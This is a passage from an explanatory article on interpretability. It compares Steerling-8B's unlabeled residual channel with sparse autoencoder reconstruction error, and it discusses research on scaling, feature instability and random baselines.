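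As in the image classifiers, keeping a concept out of the side channel makes the concept more useful to someone who wants to change it, but does not reduce the need for the channel. Knowing that a text is sports news determines almost none of its words, so the unnamed layer has to supply the information needed to choose them. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe hybrid designs with side channels as giving up some of the match between explanation and computation to gain capability.

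### The remainder in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder raises a similar accounting problem in models that developers trained without any concepts. It learns to approximate a hidden state h by a sum ĥ of a few feature vectors, which leaves an error e:

h = ĥ + e.

If researchers replace h with ĥ, the model loses whatever information the error contained. If they add the error back, the model behaves exactly as before, but part of its computation is again unlabeled. The error plays the same role as Steerling-8B's residual, and in both cases the sum is exact however good or bad the features are. A sparse autoencoder's features have no labels at first, so in this respect they are more like Steerling-8B's discovered concepts than its named ones.

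A sparse autoencoder usually describes a model that has already been trained, and that training did not encourage hidden states that suit the autoencoder's features. Steerling-8B learns its concepts and hidden states together, and dropout trains it to work without the residual. Guide Labs can therefore reduce the residual by changing the model, whereas someone who uses a sparse autoencoder can only improve the description.

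Larger sparse autoencoders leave less unexplained. Madsen and colleagues cite Leo Gao and colleagues (2025), who found that reconstruction quality improves with the autoencoder's size according to a power law. This law allows for some error that remains at any size.

A small reconstruction error would still not show that the features are meaningful. Madsen and colleagues also cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random starting point produces different features. They also found that random baselines did as well as trained autoencoders on some common tests, including attempts to change a model's behaviour by editing features. Madsen and colleagues use these findings to argue for building concepts into a model from the start. But Steerling-8B's discovered concepts also get their names only after training, and neither a high concept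 share nor a small reconstruction error shows that those names are accurate.
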